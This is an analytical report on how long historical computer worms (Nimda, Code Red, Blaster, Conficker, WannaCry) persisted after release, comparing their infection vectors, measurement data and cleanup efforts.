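The three modes are ways of choosing targets, not separate vectors, and on that day the worm attacked every target through the same Windows flaw. A patched machine was safe from all three modes, so mixing them could speed up the spread but could not get the worm back onto a patched machine, whereas a guessed password might.

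Recovered machines in the model also stay immune, so every simulated outbreak ends, and the longest-lasting ones are those that spread slowly. The fastest mix was 40% global, 20% local and 40% neighbourhood probing, and it also infected the most machines. Among mixes of local and neighbourhood probing, the one with a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 lasted longest, but it infected no more machines in the end than faster ones did.

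## Nimda: five vectors at once

Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001 and attacked both IIS web servers and workstations, the ordinary Windows computers people use for email and web browsing. It had several ways onto a machine, whereas Conficker's three probing modes all led to the same Windows flaw. On the day Nimda appeared, CERT/CC classified its five vectors by the kinds of machine the worm spread from and to.

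| Vector | Direction | Did a person have to act? | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Workstation to workstation | Yes, but opening or previewing the message was often enough | A patch for Internet Explorer, and not running the attachment |
| Open network shares | Workstation to workstation | Yes, by opening or previewing a file in a shared folder | Removing shares or limiting who could write to them |
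| Infected web pages | Server to workstation | Yes, by visiting the site | The same Internet Explorer patch, or switching off JavaScript |
| Flaw in IIS | Workstation to server | No | A patch for IIS |
| Back doors left by earlier worms | Workstation to server | No | Removing the back door |

The email looked empty but carried a program as an attachment. Microsoft's mail software used Internet Explorer's code to display messages, and a flaw in older versions made the program run as soon as the user opened or previewed the message. The patch stopped only this automatic launch, so users could still infect their machines by running the attachment themselves.

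Nimda exploited the same flaw through web pages. On each server it infected, the worm added a short script to every web page it found. The script made visitors' browsers download a copy of the worm, which vulnerable browsers ran automatically. One patch blocked automatic infection through both email and web pages, so defenders did not need a separate fix for each of the five vectors.

Patches could not stop Nimda from spreading through network shares, which are folders that other computers on a network can open. The worm copied itself into every shared folder that the infected machine's user could write to. *W32/Nimda.A.mm Worm Analysis Practical* (Vecchio-Flaim, 2001) describes how it also hid a file next to Word documents, so that a colleague who opened one of the documents started the worm.

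The IIS flaw let a specially written web request reach programs outside the website's own folders. The Microsoft security bulletin for this flaw, listed in *Nimda Worm Alert* (Roculan, 2001), dates from 2000, so the patch was at least eight months old when Nimda appeared.

Nimda could enter servers through back doors left by two earlier worms, Code Red II and sadmind/IIS. SANS (2001), a security training organisation, warned that Microsoft's combined IIS patch did not remove these back doors. It cited an August 2001 survey by the internet research firm Netcraft that found them on many patched servers. Nimda could therefore infect even a fully patched server.

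### How one vector fed another

A firewall that blocked incoming web connections stopped Nimda's scans from outside but not its emails. Staniford and colleagues explain that many firewalls let mail through untouched and relied on mail servers to remove harmful attachments. Those servers recognised malicious files by their signatures, but nobody had a signature for Nimda in the first minutes or hours. At 18:00 UTC, about five hours after the surge began, Roculan reported that antivirus software did not yet detect the worm.

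Once an employee had opened the message, the workstation started scanning from inside the firewall. About half of its probes went to addresses that shared the first two of the four numbers in its own address, a block of 65,536. It needed about 131,000 probes on average to hit a particular server in that block, whereas a worm guessing at random would need 4.3 billion. Internal web servers that nobody outside could reach became easy targets, and their administrators may have seen little urgency in patching them.

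The worm then altered the pages on that server, infecting the workstations of colleagues who viewed them with an old browser. From there it could spread again through the address books and shared folders on those workstations. An employee could also bring Nimda in by visiting an infected external website, because the firewall treated the page as the answer to a request from inside.

Each infection also made the machine easier to enter. According to SANS, the worm appeared to share every folder on the computer and gave administrator rights to the Guest account, which had no password by default. In its revised advisory, CERT/CC recommended that networks block incoming web connections to machines that were not public web servers, and block the type of file transfer that Nimda used to copy itself to a server. These rules hindered the attacks on servers but did not stop the worm from spreading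 through email, shared folders or web pages.

Nimda also collected email addresses every ten days and sent itself to all of them. These emails could reinfect workstations that people had cleaned but not patched, as in the SIS model.

### How fast it spread

The best record of Nimda's first hours comes from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Staniford and colleagues plotted the web connections arriving there each second, counting only those from machines confirmed to be infected with Nimda, since Code Red was also scanning at the time. The rate rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per second in half an hour and stayed there. Probes from all sources ran at about three times that rate, so the plot may leave out some Nimda machines.

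Staniford and colleagues did not fit a growth rate to Nimda. If that half hour had covered the whole rise from 1% to 99% of the vulnerable machines, K in their Code Red model would have been about 18 per hour, ten times the value for Code Red I. This is a rough indication, because the model assumes a worm picks its targets at random and the data come from a single site.

Other observers also saw a sudden start. InformationWeek's *Dangerous New Worm Spreading* reported that TruSecure, a security company, had counted more than 11,000 infected systems by 11 a.m. on the first day. SANS, which collected reports from many networks, saw probes jump at about 13:00 GMT and taper off over the following hours. The next day Ogden (2001), in *Question about Dynamic Graphs of the Nimda worm*, noted a downward trend in CAIDA's graphs but asked whether counting sources every 15 minutes missed some infected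 machines. It probably did, since only about a quarter of Nimda's probes went to random addresses across the whole internet, but a constant undercount would not affect the trend.

Having several vectors plausibly made Nimda spread faster, but it had other advantages. Like Code Red II, it preferred nearby addresses, a strategy Staniford and colleagues thought quite successful for Code Red II, which had only one vector. Nimda could also use back doors that other worms had already opened. Its timing may have helped too, since 13:00 GMT was 9 a.m. on the US East Coast, when many office workers would have been reading their email.

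### How many machines it infected

eWeek's *Nimda Takes Over The Net* reported that observers expected millions of infections on the first day. A few days later, eWeek quoted officials at the antivirus company Network Associates, who thought about 2 million machines could ultimately be infected. In November, Vecchio-Flaim gave a reported figure of more than one million but cited no source.

The actual counts are much lower. SANS received reports of more than 86,000 addresses that probed web servers on 18 September. Some of these were probably Code Red machines, because SANS counted every source of such probes. The figure also excludes workstations whose scans never got past their company's firewall.

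Trend Micro, another antivirus company, put the number of infected machines at about 180,000 by the end of the first week. This is probably the best single estimate, although eWeek does not explain how the company arrived at it. Trend Micro placed most of the machines in the United States, while only 43% of the addresses in the SANS count were American. This may be because Trend Micro had more customers there.

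The Berkeley laboratory recorded attacks from 63,000 Nimda machines over several months, compared with 139,000 for Code Red I and 125,000 for Code Red II. Staniford and colleagues warn that the Nimda figure may be too low, because they counted only machines that launched web attacks. Nimda also probed nearby addresses more often, which would have hidden some machines from a distant laboratory, but this can't fully explain the lower count. Code Red II sent only an eighth of its probes to random addresses, half of Nimda's share, and the laboratory still recorded twice as many machines. All three totals could be too high, because machines whose addresses changed could have been counted more than once.

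There is no good evidence that Nimda infected more machines than Code Red I, which infected about 360,000. But Nimda could infect workstations running any version of Windows from 95 to 2000, as well as the IIS servers to which Code Red I was confined. The number of workstations it infected is the largest gap in the data, because most counts rely on web scans that reached an outside sensor.

### Why it was hard to remove

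Nimda inserted itself into existing programs, so starting an ordinary application could start the worm again. It left copies throughout the file system and changed Windows settings to hide them. If a user set Windows to show hidden files, the worm reversed the change. Vecchio-Flaim advised owners to restart and scan a second time because Nimda tried to replace deleted files.

CERT/CC and SANS both recommended reformatting the drive and reinstalling everything. Alan King, an IT consultant, told eWeek that rebuilding a server typically took about two hours. At that rate, a company with 100 infected servers would have needed 200 hours of work, or five weeks for one person, not counting workstations.

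Removal became easier within weeks. By 24 September most antivirus products could detect Nimda, and Symantec offered a removal tool, which it updated on 9 October. The tool repaired infected files and reversed many of the worm's changes, but neither Vecchio-Flaim nor Symantec could promise that a cleaned machine was safe, because someone might have entered through the openings Nimda had made.

The number of vectors was only part of what made Nimda hard to remove, since a worm with a single vector could also have infected programs and hidden its files. But the copies that Nimda left in shared folders not only had to be removed but could also reinfect a clean machine. One neglected computer could put new copies into a folder that the whole office used.

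### The new versions of autumn 2001

Nimda had no update channel, so every change required releasing a new version that had to infect machines itself. The worm left openings that let an intruder control infected machines one at a time, but these openings did not connect the copies to an operator.

Vecchio-Flaim's analysis, dated 11 November 2001, describes five later versions, B to F, and lists a sixth, G, without describing it.

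- Version B was smaller and overwrote files instead of attaching itself to them. It also used different file names.
- Version C did exactly what the original did, in compressed form.
- Version D, which somebody mailed out at the end of October, was compressed as well and carried a different copyright notice.
- Version E had several minor repairs and used file names resembling those of Windows itself, to make detection less likely.
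- Version F worked in the same way as D.

None of these descriptions includes a new vector, so a machine that was safe from all five of the original's vectors should also have been safe from the later versions.

Changing the names could still help the worm get past some defences. On the first day, security vendors had advised companies to filter out emails with an attachment called readme.exe. Versions B and E used other names, so a filter that looked only for readme.exe would have let them through. Companies could avoid this by blocking all attachment types that Windows can run.

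It is unclear whether the new versions prolonged the outbreak. The Berkeley laboratory identified Nimda by the web requests it sent, and version C presumably sent the same requests as the original. A total based on those requests can't show how many infections each version caused.

### Still spreading in 2002

Most of the security companies that eWeek contacted thought that Nimda's spread had levelled off within a week. On 13 November, eight weeks after the worm's release, *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported that Nimda was still making about 5 billion infection attempts a day. Song's employer, Arbor Networks, monitored a large section of the internet. The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of infected machines, because some reports to SANS suggested that a single machine could send the same sequence of 16 requests to one target as many as 13 times.

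Song was answering people who wondered why Nimda had not declined as Code Red had. The comparison is misleading because Code Red I spread only during part of each month and Code Red II was designed to stop on 1 October. Nimda's persistence might have looked less unusual beside a worm without such a timer.

*Aging Worms Still Crawl, Threaten Net* (Costello, 2002), a news report of 6 May, provides the most useful later evidence. Almost eight months after the release, Arbor found Nimda infections fairly level, though its data were preliminary. SecurityFocus, which collected attack reports, saw a consistent level with a small recent increase, and TruSecure saw a slight decline. Since September, Arbor had seen about 5 million addresses with Nimda, Code Red or Code Red II, but the report does not break this total down by worm. It also describes a growing number of Code Red II infections, although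 Song had declared that worm dead in November, so the worm labels may not be reliable.

In *A year of WormCatching*, a conference abstract from the same year, Thompson (2002) promised to discuss how Nimda kept going and when two versions of Code Red had died out. Thompson's project had been collecting worm attacks with automatic sensors. The abstract gives no numbers, so it adds only that Nimda was still active in 2002.

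These observations show that Nimda lasted at least eight months, but they don't provide a half-life, because they are three companies' descriptions of the level as flat, slightly up or slightly down, not a series of counts. Song expected both worms to remain a constant presence on the internet for some time, and thought real improvement was unlikely until owners patched or upgraded the existing IIS servers.

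Two of the experts in Costello's report attributed Nimda's persistence to people who connected new computers to the internet without patching them. This explanation does not depend on Nimda having five vectors, since a worm that used only the IIS flaw would also have found those machines. Code Red I, which had one vector, survived into 2002.

The other vectors may still have contributed. After an office patched its servers, its workstations could have kept getting reinfected through shared folders, and the emails the worm sent every ten days gave it another chance to infect careless users' machines. The Berkeley counts could not show this effect because they included only web attacks. Measuring it would have required tracking individual machines and recording how each was reinfected after cleaning.

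Antivirus data could have filled part of the gap, because the software also checks email and files. In May 2002, Trend Micro received more than 1,500 reports of Nimda activity in 24 hours. But such reports can include blocked infections, and Costello doesn't break them down by vector.

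## Worms with one vector that also lasted for years

Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry each spread by essentially one exploit, and all four attacked Microsoft software for which a patch already existed. If Nimda lasted because it had five vectors, these worms should have died out sooner.

| Worm | Vector | Peak | Latest reliable sighting | What the later figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
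| Code Red I | Flaw in IIS web servers | More than 359,000 addresses on 19 July 2001 | May 2002 | Attacks reaching network sensors |
| Slammer | Flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software | More than 75,000 machines in ten minutes, January 2003 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Blaster | Flaw in a Windows service for remote requests | About 106,000 addresses in a day, August 2003 | August 2005, hundreds of copies a day | Copies removed from computers |
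| WannaCry | Flaw in Windows file sharing | Not compared | April to June 2026, about 5,100 users | Attacks blocked by antivirus software |

The Slammer figure comes from Paxson's *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (2005). Slammer shows how fast a worm with one exploit can spread, but this report has no dated count from later years to show how long it lasted, so the comparison of lifespans relies on the other three.

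### Code Red and the machines nobody patched

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm with a network telescope of about 16 million unused addresses and two smaller networks. They counted an address as infected if it sent at least two web connection attempts to nonexistent machines. By this count, Code Red I infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. When it became active again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 addresses in the first day.

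Moore and colleagues attributed the difference to patching, which would mean that owners had fixed about a quarter of the machines. Staniford and colleagues had inferred from the worm's slower growth that about 60% were no longer vulnerable. Address changes inflate a one-day count by only about 14%, so they can't explain the gap. It is therefore quite uncertain how many owners had patched by August, but many clearly had not. Most of the victims were home users and small businesses, despite the attention that large companies received.

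A restart removed Code Red I from a machine but left the flaw open, so the worm could infect the machine again. On 19 July it was scanning so heavily that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

In the SIS model, such a worm can survive on a small number of unpatched machines. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server initially infected 1.8 others per hour among about 360,000 vulnerable ones. That rate falls in proportion to the number of servers still vulnerable. If an infected server keeps the worm for a week on average, then loses it without getting the patch, the worm survives as long as each server infects at least one other in that week. This requires a rate of 1/168, or about 0.006 per hour, which is possible with about 1,200 vulnerable servers. If the average infection lasted only a day, the worm would need about 8,300.

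One exploit could have kept Code Red I spreading until owners had patched more than 99% of the vulnerable servers. This estimate assumes that infected machines scan all month, but the worm's timer stopped the scanning for part of each month, so the worm actually needed more vulnerable servers to keep spreading. Still, a fast worm with one vector can start far above the threshold for sustained spread, while two slow vectors together may only just reach it.

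### Blaster in 2003 and 2004

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used. Its author copied the exploit from code that a researcher had posted publicly on 26 July. New versions and other worms using the same flaw appeared within days. One of them, Welchia, tried to install the patch on the machines it infected and did considerable damage in the process.

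American researchers recorded the Blaster outbreak with a network telescope covering 1/256 of all internet addresses, then repeated the measurement in August and September 2004. Because the worm worked through addresses in order, they looked for machines that tried the port it attacked on 256 consecutive addresses. Between four and ten sources a day had probed that port before the flaw became public, and the number rose to between 100 and 300 a day before the worm arrived, so ordinary scanning added little to the count.

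In its first hours Blaster doubled every nine minutes. The telescope recorded nearly 15,000 addresses in the busiest hour and about 106,000 in the busiest day. The count began to fall within eight hours, with a half-life of about 12 hours, and kept falling for roughly four days. It then stayed fairly constant for months, though at the earlier rate of decline it would have dropped to a single machine in about a week.

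A year later the telescope still recorded up to 500 addresses an hour and 4,100 a day, about 3% of the hourly peak and 4% of the daily peak. Over the two months it recorded more than 200,000 addresses. Because home connections change address, the researchers also counted blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses and found about 90,000 with at least one infection. The block count is a better guide to the number of infected computers than the address total, although a computer whose provider moves it between blocks would still be counted more than once.

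The researchers blamed owners who either did not know that their computers had the worm or did not care enough to remove it. Their main evidence was that the telescope's figures hardly changed in January 2004, when Microsoft released a removal tool that millions of people downloaded. Activity rose and fell with the working day in the eastern United States and was highest on Mondays. This suggests that people switched the infected computers off and on daily, but Blaster started again each time Windows did.

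They also argued that the worm had moved to new machines as people cleaned or retired the old ones. Almost none of the addresses from 2004 (0.5%) had appeared during the outbreak. Changing addresses could produce that by themselves, so the researchers compared larger blocks:

| Unit compared | Share of 2004 units absent in 2003 | Share of 2003 units absent in 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single address | 99.5% | 99.5% |
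| Block of 256 addresses | 73% | 85% |
| Block of 65,536 addresses | 37% | 21% |

The larger blocks make real movement more plausible, but the telescope picked up too little of Blaster's activity to show how much there was. A copy of the worm chose a random starting address 60% of the time and otherwise started near its own address, so only about one launch in 430 began inside the telescope. Two such samples could differ considerably even if the same computers had been infected throughout. The infected population looked similar in other respects, with about 55% of it in the United States both times.

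Two years after the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of the worm a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. This is good evidence that Blaster persisted, because each removal means the worm was actually on a computer. Few of the detections came from computers with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which switched on a firewall by default. That update therefore probably did more against Blaster than the removal tool had.

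### Telling one worm's scans from another's

A passive network telescope records only connection requests. Blaster, Welchia and a person running an attack tool would all try the same port, so these records are weak evidence that an old worm is still active. Pang, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2004) studied traffic to four unused networks, using programs that answered incoming connections so that the sender went on to the next step of its attack. This often let them identify the specific exploit. They filtered the traffic first because answering everything would have overloaded the system.

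*Internet Background Radiation*, Pang's talk on the same work, reports as its main finding that probes from worms and autorooters heavily dominated the traffic. An autorooter is a tool that automatically scans for vulnerable machines and breaks into them, but does not necessarily copy itself onward. Blaster's exploit was public code that anyone could put in such a tool. An exploit seen years later therefore proves that someone or something is still using it, but not that the original worm is still active.

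Pang and colleagues studied unwanted internet traffic when one-exploit worms such as Blaster were recent. Wustrow, Karir and colleagues returned to the subject six years later in *Internet Background Radiation Revisited* and found Conficker still producing a lot of this traffic. In *A Brief History of Scanning*, Allman, Paxson and Terrell use 12.5 years of records from one site to date the onset of unwanted scanning to the late 1990s.

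### WannaCry in 2025 and 2026

WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Nine years later, Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) ranked it second among ransomware families. It attacked about 5,100 of the 71,860 customers hit by ransomware that quarter, or 7.14%.

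WannaCry's share has not clearly fallen. It was 7.08% in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Mobile statistics* (2025) and 5.87%, or roughly 4,500 of more than 77,000 people, in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026). The ranking slightly overstates WannaCry's prominence, because Kaspersky files much ransomware under generic labels, including the top entry in the latest list.

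The software blocked the attack in each of these cases. The attempt may have come from an infected computer on the same network, an old file on a disk, or a criminal reusing the program. IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* reports that criminals had reworked WannaCry to remove the kill switch that stopped the first outbreak, so later detections probably include modified versions. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, logged a file matching its WannaCry rule as recently as 22 July 2026. Such samples show that copies are still circulating, but a file uploaded for analysis doesn't show that a computer was infected.

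The evidence is therefore good on how long the WannaCry family lasted but poor on the original outbreak. We can't derive a half-life from it, because Kaspersky's data cover only its own customers, who all have antivirus software.

### Did the worms with several vectors keep more machines?

Worms with one exploit can last for a year or more, so a long life alone is not evidence that extra vectors mattered. Nimda's eight months look unremarkable beside Blaster's two years. Paxson describes Code Red I coming back after Code Red II had shut itself off, while Nimda was being "slowly cleaned up". One would expect the opposite if Nimda's extra vectors had protected it, although a remark on a lecture slide is weak evidence.

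A reasonable reply is that almost any successful worm leaves a few neglected machines scanning for years, and that only a large population that stays large needs explaining. The telescope figures support this fairly well. Blaster's daily count fell by 96% in a year. Conficker, which had gained extra vectors by its second version, had a half-life of about a year and a half in the median country, so about 63% of its infected machines would have remained a year after the peak. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

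Microsoft, however, reported that its removal tool cleaned 8 million computers infected with Blaster in January 2004, about 75 times the telescope's highest daily count. Braverman wrote in *Win32/Blaster*, a 2005 Microsoft account, that Blaster had copied itself to more computers than any other malicious software in history. If 8 million is right, a worm with one exploit had millions of infected machines five months after its release. At the same age, Conficker had just under 4.6 million addresses by the Working Group's count.

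The telescope researchers could not explain the discrepancy. They checked their data against DShield, a project that pools firewall logs from tens of thousands of devices. It had recorded at most 208,000 addresses in a day, roughly the same order of magnitude as their own count. Neither method recorded any attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet. Blaster's way of choosing addresses could account for part of the shortfall, and firewalls for another part. The telescope's count also barely moved while Microsoft was cleaning millions of machines, which suggests that the telescope was detecting largely different computers from the ones Microsoft cleaned.

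The reply is therefore unproven. The telescope probably measured the shape of Blaster's decline better than its size, and the shape supports the reply if the hidden machines were cleaned up about as quickly as the visible ones. Microsoft's figure of 8 million is a reason to doubt that they were. No count of the machines still infected with Nimda is good enough to test the reply.

### What else differs between these worms

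Even a firm difference in persistence between Conficker and Blaster would not show that vectors caused it, because the worms differ in many other ways:

- Code Red and Slammer attacked server software, whereas Blaster attacked ordinary Windows computers, which are far more numerous and often have no administrator.
- Blaster initially doubled every nine minutes and Code Red I every 23. A faster worm can survive on a smaller share of unpatched machines.
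- Microsoft had released the patch 16 days before the first version of Code Red and 26 days before Blaster, whereas the patches for Nimda's flaws were months old, so the early victims of each were not equally careless.
- Code Red I vanished on a restart, Code Red II had an end date and WannaCry a kill switch, while Blaster had none of these limits.
- Owners notice ransomware at once when it encrypts their files. Somebody with Blaster might not notice anything for a year, and Conficker also switched off antivirus products.
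- Rival worms competed for the same machines. Code Red II restarted each machine a day after infecting it, which would also have cleared Code Red I from it, and Welchia closed the flaw that Blaster needed.
- Microsoft built a removal tool for Blaster, and the later firewall protected computers from any worm that relied on reaching a Windows service from outside.
- Researchers counted different things, from telescope addresses to blocked attacks, over periods from an hour to three months.

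Some of these differences would make a one-vector worm look shorter-lived than it should, and others longer-lived. A statistical comparison of half a dozen worms could not separate the effects of at least eight differences.

The comparison also leaves out worms that never became famous. The Lion worm of March 2001 also had a single exploit, for name-server software, and Moore and colleagues mention it among several worms that had only limited spread. Counting worms like Lion would make single-vector worms look less durable as a group, though small multi-vector worms are presumably missing from the record too. Comparing versions of the same worm, which share code and authors, avoids more of these problems than comparing unrelated worms. Conficker allows this, because version A had one vector and version B had three.

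## Conficker's added vectors and its infections after the authors left

Conficker's first two versions make a better comparison than two unrelated worms. Variant A spread through one flaw in Windows. Variant B, a rewrite that appeared on 29 December 2008, used the same flaw but could also spread by guessing passwords and through USB sticks. By April 2009 defenders had cut the worm's authors off from most of the infected machines, but it persisted for years without them. Its later history therefore depended mainly on its vectors and on how the machines' owners behaved.

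### One flaw, already patched

Variant A attacked the part of Windows that answers requests from other computers, such as those to share files and printers. A malformed request could make Windows 2000, XP or Server 2003 run an intruder's code without a password. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran note in *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points* that accounts of an exploit surfaced in September 2008, the month before the patch, and that somebody was reportedly selling one for $37.80.

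Variant A could infect only computers that were unpatched, switched on and reachable. A firewall stopped the worm unless the owner had allowed file and printer sharing through it. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, write that hundreds of millions of computers received the patch within weeks and that variant A was "not very successful at propagating" mostly for that reason. This is Microsoft's view of its own patch, however, and Asghari and colleagues cite a figure that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

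Conficker's variant A skipped addresses in Ukraine and shut itself down on any computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

Conficker's variant A did most of its spreading almost at once. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, plotted the number of addresses that scanned for the vulnerable service each hour. The hourly count rose sharply early on 21 November 2008 and reached 114,911 that afternoon. Its highest value before variant B was 145,586, on 1 December, and the daily pattern stayed fairly stable through December. Porras and colleagues saw the same levelling off in their *honeynet*, a set of decoy computers that attract attacks. They concluded that variant A had reached its critical mass almost immediately.

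### Passwords and USB sticks

Variant B's first addition was an attack on shared folders, including the hidden ones that Windows keeps for administrators. An infected machine tried more than 240 common passwords from a built-in list. It also used whatever access the logged-in user had, so a strong password did not protect a computer if someone with rights to it was logged in to an infected machine.

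This vector could infect computers that the exploit could not, including fully patched machines and those running Windows 7, which never had the flaw. The password vector worked best inside offices, where many computers share folders and staff often have rights on each other's machines.

Variant B could spread without a network by copying itself to removable drives, along with a file that Windows read when somebody plugged the drive in. Windows then showed a menu with the option "Open folder to view files", and choosing it started the worm. An infected drive could carry the worm past a firewall or to a computer with no internet connection.

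| Vector | Machines it could infect | What closed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit (variants A and B) | Unpatched Windows computers that accepted requests from the network | The October 2008 patch |
| Shared folders (variant B) | Computers with weak passwords, or open to a user who was logged in on an infected machine, patched or not | Strong passwords and tighter access rights |
| USB sticks (variant B) | Computers that offered to run programs from a stick, whether or not they were online | A Windows update of February 2011 that restricted this feature |

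### The rise at the end of December

The telescope recorded more scanning from 29 December 2008, the day variant B came out. For that period Aben had data from only a block of 65,536 of the telescope's roughly 16 million addresses, so the size of the increase can't be compared with the November outbreak, though its date is clear.

Infected machines scanned the internet for the flaw no matter how they had caught the worm, so the telescope also detected those infected through USB sticks. The scans are therefore a reasonable guide to the overall growth of variant B, but they don't reliably show which vector caused it.

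Honeynet traffic was steady in December, but around the 31st it began to follow a strong daily rhythm, with more scans over time. Porras and colleagues attributed this to vectors such as USB sticks, which depend on people being at their desks. They had also registered some of the web addresses that infected machines called. Variants A and B called different ones, so they could count each variant separately. Variant A stayed at about 500,000 IP addresses a day, while variant B, only weeks old, had two to three times as many. In early February they estimated that variant A had about a million active infections and variant B under three million.

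Aben compared the addresses recorded by the telescope and a sinkhole on 25 January 2009. The telescope had 1.27 million, the sinkhole had 1.51 million, and only 580,722 appeared in both. If the two had detected machines independently, that overlap would imply about 3.3 million addresses in total. Scans from other sources probably inflate the estimate, but it is close to Porras and colleagues' combined count for the two variants.

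It is tempting to credit all of variant B's extra size to its two new vectors, and Porras and colleagues do suspect that they contributed a great deal. But variant B differed from variant A in other ways:

- It no longer spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard. Ukraine and Russia had many more infections with variant B than with variant A.
- It shut down a list of antivirus products, which probably made infections last longer.
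- It carried its own database of where internet addresses are located, which variant A had to download and used in choosing how to attack.

The new vectors are still the most plausible main cause. Variant A had stopped growing, which suggests that it had run out of machines it could reach. Better self-defence alone would not have let the worm reach new ones. Removing the keyboard check would have, but only in a few countries.

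### Two years of growth, then a slow decline

In the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues followed, infections typically peaked in the last weeks of 2010, two years after the patch. At the peak, the number of infected machines ranged across countries from 0.01% to more than 1% of broadband subscribers, with a median of 0.1%.

After that the median country lost 37% of its infections per year, the slow ones 23%, and the fastest more than 50%.

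| Country | Weekly rate of decline | Fall per year | Half-life | Time to fall to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | About 0.005 | 23% | 2 years 8 months | Nearly 9 years |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 1 year 6 months | 5 years |
| Fast | Above 0.013 | More than 50% | Less than a year | Less than 3½ years |

A high peak did not go with a slow decline. Belarus had the fastest decline of all and a peak well above the median.

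Microsoft's figures, which come from antivirus software instead of a sinkhole, also show a decline. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising*, the company reported that average infections with Conficker and a second group of worms called Autorun fell by more than a third between 2011 and the second half of 2012. The two methods cover different computers, so their agreement is fairly reassuring.

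Asghari and colleagues looked for an event that could have started the decline but found none. Police made arrests in mid-2011, but by then infections were already falling and the worm's authors had lost most of the botnet. Asghari and colleagues attribute the decline to the worm running out of vulnerable machines, and add that company administrators may finally have got reinfections under control.

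They also rule out a patch as the cause of the decline, because all the patches for Conficker were out by early 2009. They overlook the update of February 2011, which closed most of the USB vector on Windows XP and Vista. It came a few weeks too late to have started the decline in the typical country. It could have helped to keep the decline going, although the machines that needed it most didn't install updates.

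### What national cleanup centres achieved

Several countries set up centres to find infected customers, notify them through their internet providers and help them clean their machines. An OECD report listed such schemes in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in late 2011. Asghari and colleagues expected these countries to do better, but found no clear sign of it in the growth, peak or decline of Conficker infections. A test comparing the rate of decline in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

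In most of these countries, most of the infections were within the providers' reach. In 2013 home internet providers still hosted 82% of the infections in Germany and 74% in Australia. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the data on Conficker, so the centres there don't seem to have ignored it. Some providers may have decided that a worm without an operator was not worth calling customers about.

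With so few countries running a centre, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. The German centre opened in 2010, and its staff told Asghari and colleagues that much of the national response to Conficker had come earlier. The Dutch numbers suggest some effect. Home providers' share of the country's infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, because those providers cleaned up faster than other networks. Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, also had consistently low infection rates, though that could have other causes. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether notification can work, and stronger evidence that the schemes did little against this worm.

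Wealth and software piracy predicted the peaks much better. Asghari and colleagues divided each country's peak by its share of Windows XP and Vista users. Countries one standard deviation above the average in piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries one standard deviation below it. In the same comparison for development in information technology, the less developed countries had peaks 2.2 times as high. The two factors accounted for 78% of the variation. People with pirated copies of Windows often switch off updates because they fear losing the software, which leaves the flaw unpatched and also blocks Microsoft's automatic removal tool.

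### Slower than the replacement of Windows XP

Even if nobody removed Conficker, infections would decline as old computers broke or were thrown away. Asghari and colleagues therefore compared Conficker's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. The two were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.26), and in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than XP and Vista. The researchers infer that people with Conficker were less likely than the average user to replace or upgrade their computers.

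That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. If owners replaced infected computers at the ordinary rate while the worm kept infecting a few more, the total would also fall more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista.

The comparison also assumes that Conficker could infect only older versions of Windows. Asghari and colleagues list Windows 2000, XP, Vista and two server versions as vulnerable, which is correct for the exploit. But Batchelder and colleagues describe password attacks on file shares as the main way the worm compromised computers running recent versions of Windows. Some owners may have upgraded to Windows 7 and had their computers infected again.

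### What a constant spreading rate hides

Märtens and colleagues tried to separate spreading from cleaning, using the same sinkhole records. They took the SIS equation and let the cleanup rate δ change over time:

dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − δ(t)y

The model keeps the infection rate β constant because the worm's authors had abandoned it and its code hardly changed after April 2009. Nobody knows how many machines were vulnerable, so the model assumes that the worm had infected 90% of them at the peak.

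They modeled cumulative cleanup as a polynomial and fitted its coefficients to the worldwide count. Their preferred version has five adjustable parameters and fits the data closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.99. In the more detailed versions, the cleanup rate starts very low, rises sharply and then levels off at a high value, which would mean defenders became much more effective in the middle of the outbreak.

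This conclusion is unsafe because it assumes a constant rate of spread, which can change even when the code does not. USB sticks became less dangerous after the February 2011 update, and password guessing depends on how many folders people share and how well they protect them. If the rate of spread, β, fell during 2010 and 2011, a model with a fixed β would make the drop look like better cleaning. Not every version spread in the same way, either. In Microsoft's data from 2011, variant C, which Microsoft calls Conficker.D, appears only as infections already on a machine when its owner installed antivirus software, never as an attack on another machine.

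The cleanup rate is the slope of the polynomial, and the published coefficients for the preferred version make it negative for about the first 37 weeks, until roughly October 2009, which is impossible. The negative rate seems to compensate for infections growing faster in 2009 than the constant rate of spread allows. The cleanup rate also starts below zero in the simpler and more complicated versions for which Märtens and colleagues give coefficients. A likely reason is that variant B, with its new vectors, spread faster in its first year than later, although a polynomial can also fit poorly at the edges of the data.

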